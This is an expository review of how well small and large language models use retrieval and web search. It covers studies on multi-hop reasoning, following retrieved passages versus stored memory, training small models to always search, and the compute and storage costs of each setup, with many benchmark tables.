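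Some retrievers keep a vector for each word-piece instead of one for the whole text. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of queries and documents, single vectors need exponentially more numbers than these multi-vector representations. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a fine-tuned multi-vector retriever found 99.8% of the correct documents for unseen questions about people's likes, while a fine-tuned single-vector one found 6.8%. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that common retrievers have predictable blind spots for certain entities, and a retriever that misses an entity can't complete a chain of facts that passes through it.

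### Answers that are present but unused

A model can also fail to connect the facts after retrieval has found them. Zarrinkia tested this on 500 questions from each of three multi-hop sets, using KET-RAG, which retrieves both graph facts and ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B answered from about 10,000 tokens of retrieved material. The table gives percentages.

| Question set | Answer present in the retrieved text | Answered correctly | Errors with the answer present |
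|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8 | 67.0 | 84 |
| MuSiQue | 77.2 | 23.6 | 73 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 81.0 | 31.4 | 80 |

Zarrinkia classifies errors as reasoning failures when the retrieved text contains the answer, but some may be retrieval failures because the test checked only for the words of the final answer. A passage with the bridge entity could still be missing, and a common answer could appear by chance. The check also misses some evidence. On HotpotQA, the model correctly answered 19 of the 46 questions without a matching string, perhaps because some answers are "yes" or "no" or because it already knew them. The collections were also small, so retrieval rates would probably be lower with a web search.

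Even so, the figures suggest that the *g* of 0.9 in the earlier example is too high for a small model. When the answer was present, the model got 69.6% of HotpotQA questions right, which is about 0.83 per hop because each question has two hops. On MuSiQue the figure was 27.5%, or roughly 0.6 per hop.

Many of the failures were refusals. On MuSiQue, the eight-billion-parameter model replied that it didn't know in 52.0% of cases. Zarrinkia then asked it to break each question into patterns like those in a database query and fill them in one at a time from the same retrieved text. Refusals fell to 20.6%, and correct answers rose from 23.6% to 28.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, correct answers rose from 31.4% to 45.6%, and a plain instruction to work step by step raised them further, to 52.6%. A small model can therefore fail to split a question into steps even when no further search is needed, and the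 simpler instruction may help it most.

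## What a small model must still be able to do

Retrieval supplies facts, but a small model must still recognize when a search is needed and write a query that finds something useful. It then has to pick out the relevant sentence, rely on it over its own memory, and often combine it with others. Most of these skills improve with size, although larger models seem less likely to follow a retrieved passage over their own memory. All of these skills depend heavily on training.

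### Reading the right passage

Early on, researchers doubted that small models could combine the facts they retrieved. BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) tested this in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* with questions that depend on several short statements. For example, to work out what type of body Phobos is, a model has to combine "Phobos orbits Mars", "Mars is a kind of planet" and "Moons orbit planets". Each question came with up to 25 statements, and up to 12 of them were needed to answer it.

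The reader was Flan-T5, a later version of Google's T5, with about 250 million parameters. The retriever missed at least one necessary statement for about 85% of the 340 questions, and the reader got 19% of those right. When the retriever found every necessary statement, the reader still got only 34% right.

Larger versions did better, but the 11-billion-parameter one scored only 51.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. Given a single statement that contained the answer, it scored 59.7. Much of the shortfall therefore had causes other than difficulty combining facts. Some of the shortfall came from the scoring. In a check of 50 Flan-T5 answers based on such single statements, 32% were correct but scored low because of their wording, while 18% ignored the statement.

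These models are long out of date. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) is a newer test of nanochat, a family of small models with public training data. It used questions whose answers appear in that data. The models received no passage, a 200-word extract from a web page containing the answer, or, for the SQuAD reading-comprehension set, the passage from which the question was written. The table gives the percentage of answers that a larger model judged correct, averaged over two or three versions of each size.

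| Model size | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, web extract | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, original passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 billion | 22.5 | 48.4 | 17.1 | 73.8 |
| 2.2 billion | 27.7 | 52.4 | 22.2 | 76.8 |

On Natural Questions, adding a passage raised the smallest model's score from about 1% to 2%, while the larger models gained about 25 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from a passage, because the smallest model's score grew by the largest factor, but that model could barely read at all.

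Stored knowledge helped the larger models read only slightly better. Given the original SQuAD passage, they scored about five points higher on questions whose answers had appeared in their training data than on other questions. Irrelevant text had a larger effect. The best 1.9-billion-parameter version correctly answered 49.2% of Natural Questions with the web extract alone, 44.7% with one irrelevant passage added and 37.8% with four.

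*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. Pandey gave models a passage containing the answer to questions they could not answer alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then got 10.0% exactly right, the 3-billion one 12.8% and the 7-billion one 14.6%. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given such a passage for questions it had already answered correctly from memory, it got only 58.4% of them right.

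These figures probably understate what small models can do. Pandey picked passages by searching for the answer's wording, so some may mention the answer only in passing, whereas Gu and colleagues had a model check that each web page answered the question. Exact matching is also harsh, and it marked "between 1887 and 1889" wrong as the date of the Eiffel Tower's construction because the expected answer was 1889. More lenient scoring raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 14.6% to about 21%. That is still low, and the model often refused to answer or wrote something unrelated to the passage. A large part of the problem seems to be that Pandey used general-purpose models that had not been trained to read search results.

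### Preferring the passage to memory

A model that finds the right sentence may still give the answer it learned in training. Larger models seem more prone to this, probably because they are more confident in what they learned. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports that larger models stay closer to their stored knowledge, and that models are less likely to change their answers about well-known facts, such as world capitals, than about Olympic winners. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) finds the same effect of size in models that process both images and text.

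Ponkshe and colleagues measured this preference with altered passages like the one that moved Einstein's birth to 1889. They took 1,000 facts from the training data and had a larger model rewrite the supporting passage to back a plausible false value. The score is a margin:

M = log P(original value) − log P(false value)

The model favors the true value when the margin is positive and the false value when it is negative. The table compares QueryLM with conventional models of the same size and training compute, all fine-tuned on many search examples.

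| Model | No passage | Correct passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional 400M | 0.17 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| QueryLM 400M | 0.12 | 0.63 | −1.46 |
| Conventional 1.4B | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.82 |
| QueryLM 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.82 | −1.47 |
| Conventional 3.3B | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| QueryLM 3.3B | 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.93 |

QueryLM followed the passage more closely at every size, whether the passage was true or false. If the margin uses natural logarithms, −1.46 means the false value is about four times as likely as the true one. In both families, the largest model moved least toward the false value.

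Before fine-tuning, QueryLM followed a passage no better than a conventional model that received it at the start of its text, where such a model usually gets context. The conventional model did worse only when the passage sat in the middle of a sentence, as it does in QueryLM's training. So early search training did not create the ability to follow a passage. Its clearest benefit came after fine-tuning, when QueryLM made more use of search results than a conventional model fine-tuned on the same examples.

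### Why early search training has this effect

Training puts less pressure on QueryLM to memorize facts that a search result supplies. At each position, training raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. If a conventional model has to predict Dante's birth date from memory and gives the right token a probability of 0.05, then 1 − *p* is 0.95. If QueryLM can copy the date from a search result and gives the right token a probability of 0.9, then 1 − *p* is only 0.1, and part of that smaller update strengthens copying rather than memory.

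The filter on irrelevant search results matters too, because it left QueryLM with relatively few results that it would have done better to ignore.

A model apparently needs practice with imperfect search results to use them well. Ponkshe and colleagues trained one version of their 360-million-parameter model with summaries of the page it was predicting, so the evidence was always relevant. When given real search results, that version answered 9.7% of single-fact questions correctly, while the version trained with ordinary search results answered 12.2%.

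### Training models to hold few facts

If memory competes with the passage, one option is to keep facts out of the weights. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names in their training text with placeholders such as "PERSON74" and trained pairs of models that differed only in whether names were replaced. Software makes the same replacement in each question and passage, then restores the names in the answer. The table gives accuracy on SQuAD for models trained on 2.5 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on the task.

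| Model size | Conventional, no passage | Knowledgeless, no passage | Conventional, with passage | Knowledgeless, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 11.2 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 16.1 |
| 360 million | 18.6 | 0.9 | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 33.4 | 1.8 | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| 3 billion | 39.7 | 1.9 | 50.5 | 53.9 |

The knowledgeless models lost almost all their factual recall but were slightly better at reading comprehension. The gains were larger with real retrieval. With five Wikipedia passages per question, a 1.7-billion-parameter knowledgeless model trained on more text scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, against 35.7 for its conventional counterpart. When the two could choose whether to search, the knowledgeless model searched on 56% of questions and the conventional one on 41%. Unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

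Better reading may not come from suppressing memory, though. Cohen and colleagues continued training a conventional model on text without names. Its average score on four reading tasks rose from 43.1 to 46.8, close to the 48.1 of a model trained without names from the start. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, compared with 2.9 for the model trained without names from the start. The conventional model therefore gained most of the improvement in reading while keeping most of its facts, although the extra training may account for some of the gain.

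The method leaves dates and numbers in place, so the model still learns how they are used in text, which is useful for temporal questions. But it gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, which can break the chain in a multi-hop question when two passages name the bridge entity differently.

### Teaching small models to search

Small models have the most to gain from searching but tend to search less than larger ones. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, gave Qwen3 models of different sizes a search tool and found that those below eight billion parameters used it less often on HotpotQA. Some guessed instead, and some could not write the search command in the required format.

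The usual remedy is to train the small model to imitate a larger one. The team fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the 32-billion-parameter version's successful attempts at HotpotQA questions, but this helped only slightly. The larger model often skips a search because it has memorized the fact, so the small model learned to skip searches for facts it hadn't memorized.

The team proposes a remedy called the Always-Search Policy. Under this policy, software keeps only attempts in which the larger model looked up everything it needed, and drops any that contain phrases such as "I remember". The scores below, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer. Every model could search.

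| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no extra training | 19.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 0.6B, always-search training | 47.0 | 47.4 | 62.9 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| 1.7B, no extra training | 42.3 | 39.8 | 50.6 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| 1.7B, ordinary imitation | 47.9 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 25.4 | 16.7 |
| 1.7B, always-search training | 57.6 | 58.5 | 70.6 | 29.2 | 25.2 |
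| 32B, the model imitated | 60.3 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 32.5 | 36.6 |

Always-search training improved the 0.6-billion-parameter model more than tripling its size did on every question set except MuSiQue, where the two gains were about equal. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as the model it imitated on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, but much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES. A separate language model condensed the search results for all of the models, so the small ones had less to read than they would have had on their own.

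The team found that small models do badly if they save computation by searching only when unsure. They made the models answer their most confident 5% of search queries from memory. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points on HotpotQA and the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 4.8. At 10%, the losses were 0.6 and 15.0. A small model holds so few facts that even its most confident guesses are often wrong.

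### Writing a useful query

A model that decides to search can still search for the wrong thing. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested a method in which the model splits a question and writes a query for each part. The method improved results for GPT-3.5, which they list at about 175 billion parameters, but worsened them for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which couldn't write suitable sub-questions.

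Ponkshe and colleagues separated query writing from reading by replacing each model's queries with those of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All the models had been fine-tuned to search, and the index stayed the same. At every size, the Qwen3 queries helped QueryLM less than they helped the conventional models, which suggests that QueryLM's own queries were already better than those of the conventional models.

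When both models used the same queries, QueryLM still answered more questions correctly at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so it was also better at using the search results. At 3.3 billion, the conventional model answered more correctly, probably because a conventional model of that size has stored more facts and reasons better over what it reads, and these strengths matter more than early practice with search.

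Better queries can't fix every failure of a small model. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that the 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and gave the evidence it had found to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which answered 74.7% of them correctly. They compare this with 47.9%, the trained model's ordinary HotpotQA score, and conclude that finding evidence is the main difficulty. The comparison overstates the benefit of better evidence, because the 926 questions exclude any the larger model got wrong. The small model still missed a quarter of the questions when given evidence that was good enough for the larger one.

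### When the passage is wrong

A model that follows its evidence will also follow false evidence, as QueryLM did with the altered passages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy assumes reliable search results.

A simple model shows when following is still the better choice. Suppose the passage is right with probability *e*, the model's memory is right with probability *m*, and the model follows the passage with probability *f*. If it can't tell good passages from bad ones, its accuracy is

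*f* · *e* + (1 − *f*) · *m*

This increases with *f* whenever *e* is greater than *m*. The 400-million-parameter QueryLM averages 8.8% without search, so it gains from following any source that is right more often than that. A frontier model that recalls 88% of well-known facts should follow a passage about one of them only if the source is right more than 88% of the time. For facts that changed after the knowledge cutoff, *m* is low for models of every size, so both models should usually follow a recent passage.

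The formula is too simple when passages disagree, because the model then has to choose which to follow. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on contradictory passages and found that they favored whichever came earlier. *MillStone* (2025) describes an older study in which larger models favored later passages. Either way, the order of the retrieved passages can affect the answer, so ranking them by date matters more.

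Training a model to rely on passages doesn't necessarily make it easier to distract. When Cohen and colleagues added irrelevant or misleading sentences to otherwise good evidence, the knowledgeless model's score fell from 92.0 to 82.6 and the conventional model's from 91.2 to 78.5. The right evidence was still there, so the test doesn't show what happens when the only passage is false and a model without stored facts has nothing to check it against.

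### What sets the smallest workable size

How small a model can be depends more on its reading skill than on its stored knowledge. The 1.7-billion-parameter knowledgeless model could recall almost nothing but still read slightly better than its conventional counterpart. In models without special training, reading improves sharply between about half a billion and two billion parameters. The nanochat models rose from 5.8% to 73.8% on SQuAD passages over that range, and the knowledgeless models rose from 22.0% at 360 million parameters to 59.8% at 1.7 billion.

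Training can lower that limit considerably. The 400-million-parameter QueryLM is smaller than the nanochat model that could barely read, yet it answered most TriviaQA questions with web search. A few hundred million parameters can therefore be enough for single facts if the model has learned to search and the search engine is good. Questions that chain several facts seem to need a larger model. Among the models that Liu and colleagues trained to search, the 1.7-billion-parameter one outscored the 0.6-billion-parameter one on all five sets in the table.

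Questions about recent facts don't follow this pattern. After fine-tuning, QueryLM with web search answered 20.6% of FreshQA questions at 400 million parameters, 26.2% at 1.4 billion and 25.4% at 3.3 billion. Its accuracy on fast-changing facts never exceeded 13%, and conventional models with the same fine-tuning did about as well overall. Neither adding parameters in this range nor learning to search before fine-tuning solves the problem.

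## Larger models given the same search tools

The strongest objection to the case for small models is that large models can use the same search engine, and most commercial assistants now use one. When a small model with search beats a larger model without it, the result shows that access to documents helped more than extra parameters on those questions, but not which model is better at finding and using documents.

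### Four scores for each pair of models

A fair test runs both models with and without search. Let S₀ and S₁ be the small model's scores without and with search, and L₀ and L₁ the large model's.

- Comparing S₁ with L₀ shows whether documents make up for a smaller network. Most of the evidence for small models is of this kind.
- Comparing S₁ with L₁ shows what size is still worth when both models can search.
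- S₁ − S₀ and L₁ − L₀ show how much search adds to each model.

Search narrows the gap between the models only if it helps the small one more, because

L₁ − S₁ = (L₀ − S₀) − [(S₁ − S₀) − (L₁ − L₀)]

Ponkshe and colleagues report all four scores for QueryLM, and *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports them for several families of models. Its larger question set, Seal-Hard, adds somewhat easier questions of the same kind to Seal0, described earlier, for a total of 254. One pair in the table is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. All figures are percentages, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

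| Question set | Small and large model | Small, no search | Small, with search | Large, no search | Large, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general sets | QueryLM 400M and 3.3B | 8.8 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 32.0 |
| MuSiQue (two-hop) | QueryLM 400M and 3.3B | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| FreshQA | QueryLM 400M and 3.3B | 6.0 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 28.4 |
| Seal-Hard | GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 16.9 | 60.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
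| Seal-Hard | R1-distilled Qwen 14B and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

In the first four rows, the small model with search beats the large one without it, and the large model with search beats both. So the claim for small models and the objection to it are both right. The DeepSeek row is an exception because search halved the large model's score.

Search added 43 points to GPT-5 mini's score and 26 to GPT-5's, which cut the gap between them from 21 points to under four. However, Pham and colleagues tested both models after publishing the questions and can't rule out that the models found the dataset online. Among the QueryLM models, search added about 16 points at 400 million parameters and 17 at 3.3 billion, so the gap between them grew slightly.

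The likely reason is that the larger QueryLM had learned to look facts up and stored few of them, whereas large models usually gain less from search because they already store more. A conventional model of the same size gained only about seven points from search results, though it had also never been trained to use them. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, finds that the benefit of retrieval shrinks as models grow and largely levels off by 3 billion. When the system retrieved only text the models had trained on, 72% to 92% of the benefit remained, so most of it came from supplying facts the models had seen but couldn't reproduce.

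### What size adds when both models search

In the Search-R1 results, the seven-billion-parameter model trained to search beat the three-billion-parameter one on all four multi-hop sets. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) ran a wider comparison in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*. They gave six models the same prompt and search tool, which returned five passages per search, and varied how many searches each model could make. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

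| Model | HotpotQA, one search | HotpotQA, no limit | 2WikiMultiHopQA, one search | 2WikiMultiHopQA, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 65.3 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.2 | 64.5 | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 68.5 | 7.1 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 61.0 | 77.9 | 14.1 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.4 | 80.5 | 30.6 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.2 | 92.9 | 26.2 | 36.9 |

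OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. With no limit on searches, the three strongest models beat the three small ones on both sets. On HotpotQA, o4-mini's lead over the eight-billion-parameter Llama grew from about 20 points to 28 with extra searches. But Llama with unlimited searches beat DeepSeek V3 with one search on both sets, so a test that gives two models the same search engine can still favor the smaller one if it is allowed more searches. Llama also beat the larger Qwen model in every column, so size alone doesn't determine the results.

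The study reports no scores without search, but its TriviaQA results hint that the stronger models answered many questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini scored about 86% whether it was limited to one search or had no limit, while Llama's score rose from 56% with one search to 68% without the limit.

Better search results also helped the weaker models most. When McCleary and Ghawaly replaced plain word matching with a combined search and a reranker, Qwen3 14B gained 17.9 points on HotpotQA, Llama 8.8 and o4-mini 1.1. o4-mini already scored about 92%, so it had little room to improve.

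A larger model can do better even when the prompt already contains every document needed to answer the question. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a test on MuSiQue questions with those documents at the start of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered 11.1% of three-hop questions and 16.5% of four-hop questions, while Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.4% and 33.6%. The 14B model was clearly better at combining the facts it was given, but Llama 3.1 8B also scored well above the similarly sized Qwen model, at 25.1% and 21.5%.

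Some steps can use smaller models than others. *SEARCH-R* (2026) describes a system in which a trained eight-billion-parameter model splits the question and another model writes the final answer. Results improved by 22.5% when DeepSeek V3 replaced Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model, and by 27.8% when GPT-4o-mini replaced it. The system with the small question-splitter also beat methods that used stronger models at every step. A designer could therefore use a small model to plan the searches and a larger one to read the results.

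### A small specialist against a larger generalist

Small models have sometimes beaten larger ones when both had the same text. The usual example is *MenatQA* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2023), which compared FiD, a small reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions, with general models that received only an instruction. Each of its 2,853 questions comes with a passage containing dated events. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

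| Kind of question | FiD | GPT-3.5-turbo | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods that differ from those in the passage | 41.0 | 47.3 | 52.1 |
| Events in shuffled order | 45.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 |
| Hypothetical changes to a date | 45.8 | 34.7 | 53.6 |
| All three combined | 36.1 | 28.0 | 39.8 |

FiD beat GPT-3.5-turbo on hypothetical questions, such as who would have been Twitter's CEO over a certain period if Jack Dorsey had left a year later, and on questions that combined all three difficulties. It lost to GPT-3.5-turbo on the other two kinds, and LLaMA 13B beat it on every kind. Even in 2023, the results showed only that a specialist could beat one particular larger model, not that small readers were better with dates.

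The small models' advantage over GPT-3.5-turbo probably doesn't hold against current large models, which follow instructions far better. The T5 models that beat GPT-4 on dated facts may not beat current large models either. Training on a narrow task can still make up for size, as the question-splitter in *SEARCH-R* shows, but only on that task.

### Frontier models with and without search

How much current frontier models gain from search depends on the question. Search helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a great deal in the test of fast-changing facts described earlier. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that it helped GPT-5.4 little on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. On the same questions, Google's smaller Gemma 4 scored 34.7 without search and between 48.5 and 49.4 with it, depending on the search system, but stayed below the four best models.

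Claude Mythos 5 also made only a small gain with tools on expert questions, according to Anthropic's June 2026 figures as a commenter listed them in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. It scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, a single agent scored 88.0% and several working together scored 93.3%. Frontier models are therefore very good at searching, and much of what they still get wrong on expert questions is not caused by failing to find a page.

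Frontier models' closed-book recall has improved less consistently. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error, but higher than that of every other Claude model. This fits the earlier finding that newer models do not hold measurably more facts for their size, and it means frontier models still have reason to search.

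### When search makes answers worse

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 22.4% to 11.0% on Seal-Hard came from pasting Google results into its prompt. The breakdown shows where the damage occurred.

| Seal-Hard questions | DeepSeek-R1, no search | DeepSeek-R1, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 32.9 | 15.2 |
| Answer changes slowly | 24.3 | 9.9 |
| Answer changes fast | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| About events before 2024 | 35.6 | 14.8 |
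| About events in 2025 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Search helped the model slightly where it knew almost nothing and hurt it badly where its memory was good. Pham and colleagues chose questions with misleading search results, so ordinary questions would show less harm. Some of their other examples are weak evidence. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 13.8% to 11.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search, a difference of only five questions. OpenAI's o3-mini lost about two points in one of their tests and gained about as much in another.

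Pandey gives a formula that explains why a model with a good memory has more to lose. Let *k* be the share of questions a model already answers correctly, *g* the share of the others that retrieval fixes, and *l* the share of its correct answers that retrieval spoils. The net change is

(1 − *k*) · *g* − *k* · *l*

Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. With retrieval, it correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it had missed but got 51.2% of those it had answered correctly wrong, so its score fell by about three points. At these rates, retrieval lowers a model's score if the model already knows more than about 14% of the answers. When every question came with a passage containing the answer, the model gained about four points.

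Much of the loss came from a poor search system. Pandey's index covered about 2% of English Wikipedia, and its better retriever returned a passage with the answer in the top five for only 16.3% of questions. Telling a three-billion-parameter model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference. It scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% without it and 19.5% with no passages.

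Bad pages can hurt large models too, but they seem to hurt weaker ones more. Pham and colleagues put one useful document first in the prompt and added misleading ones after it. As the number of misleading documents rose from 12 to 30, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 32.7% to 29.5%, GPT-4o-mini's from 24.0% to 3.9% and Llama 3.2 11B's from 10.2% to 2.4%. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that, on questions about research papers, small models came close to larger ones when retrieval was good, but long and noisy results hurt them more.

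Even with the misleading pages removed, leaving only the useful document in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered 49.2% of Seal-Hard questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 48.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On the 111 hardest questions, o3 scored 11.7% with low reasoning effort, 17.1% with medium and 14.4% with high.

### What each option costs

A small searching model is not always the cheapest option. As a rough rule, a network does two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. QueryLM's search results come to roughly 300 tokens. If the question, query and answer add 50 more, the work per question looks like this:

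| Setup | Tokens | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, one search | 350 | 0.28 |
| 3 billion, no search, short answer | 40 | 0.24 |
| 3 billion, no search, 500 tokens of reasoning | 540 | 3.2 |
| 3 billion, one search | 350 | 2.1 |

The small model uses about as much computation as a closed-book model seven times its size that answers in a few words, because the small model has more text to process. It saves a lot of computation only when the larger model also searches or reasons at length. Hardware can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time, so processing input is usually faster than generating output. The small searching model therefore compares more favorably on speed than the table suggests.

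DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters to process each token, but a server must keep all 671 billion available in memory.

Each additional search adds tokens and delay. Ponkshe and colleagues calculate that *k* searches of *ℓ* tokens each add *kℓ* tokens. Unless the software saves its earlier computation, an agent that rereads everything before each new search processes about *ℓ* · *k*(*k* + 1)/2 tokens, which is 6*ℓ* for three searches and 55*ℓ* for ten. McCleary and Ghawaly found that accuracy leveled off after about three searches, so a long series of searches often adds a lot of tokens and delay for little gain in accuracy.

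Chained searches also add delay because they can't run at the same time. But token counts are a poor guide to delay. In the fusion test, one search system responded about twice as fast as another while using 3.4 times as many tokens, and their scores differed by less than a point.

Search fees are the same whichever model reads the results, so they reduce the relative saving from a small model. A model of a few hundred million parameters probably costs less to run than the commercial search it calls. Ponkshe and colleagues avoided such fees by searching a local index when they prepared their training data.

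A search index needs storage and upkeep. Pandey's index held 500,000 passages, each represented by 1,024 numbers. At the same passage length, all of English Wikipedia would take about 25 million passages. With four bytes per number, the vectors alone would fill about 100 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a seven-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. The index can be compressed and kept on ordinary disks, while the model needs fast memory. Still, a small model that must work offline may need far more storage for its index than for its weights. Someone must also keep adding new pages, or the model loses its advantage on recent facts. A closed-book model needs no index, but updating its facts requires more training.

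### Which model to use

A large searching model is worth its extra cost if

*V* · (L₁ − S₁) > *C*

where *V* is the value of one more correct answer and *C* is the extra cost per question. On Seal-Hard, GPT-5 with search gave about one more correct answer than GPT-5 mini for every 28 questions. On HotpotQA, o4-mini gave one more than Llama 3.1 8B for every four or so. The first gap could easily be too small to pay for, but the second usually would not be.

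A small searching model therefore makes most sense for answering many single-fact questions from good sources, where a larger model adds little. It also makes sense when private documents must stay on a user's own machine, or when a tight budget would allow a larger model only one search. The larger model is more often worth paying for when questions require linking several facts or when sources conflict.

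A large closed-book model can be the better choice in three situations. One is when the facts are well documented and stable, though these aren't always the facts most people know. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice quiz questions. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received. The models were strong on history and geography and weak on celebrities, films and news. They also did better on questions about older periods, so questions about recent popular culture are better suited to search.

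Search can also hurt larger models when no good source is available. GPT-5.4 scored lower with a weaker search engine than it did closed-book, and DeepSeek-R1 would have done better on most kinds of Seal-Hard question if it had ignored its search results.

The last case is when no passage contains the answer, because the question calls for a calculation, an argument or a judgment. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 60% of people's information requests to chatbots need interpretation or advice rather than a fact. In its tests of three leading models, built-in web search did not consistently make the answers more reliable, fair or safe. Documents may still help with such questions, but a small model can't make up for weaker reasoning by looking up the answer.
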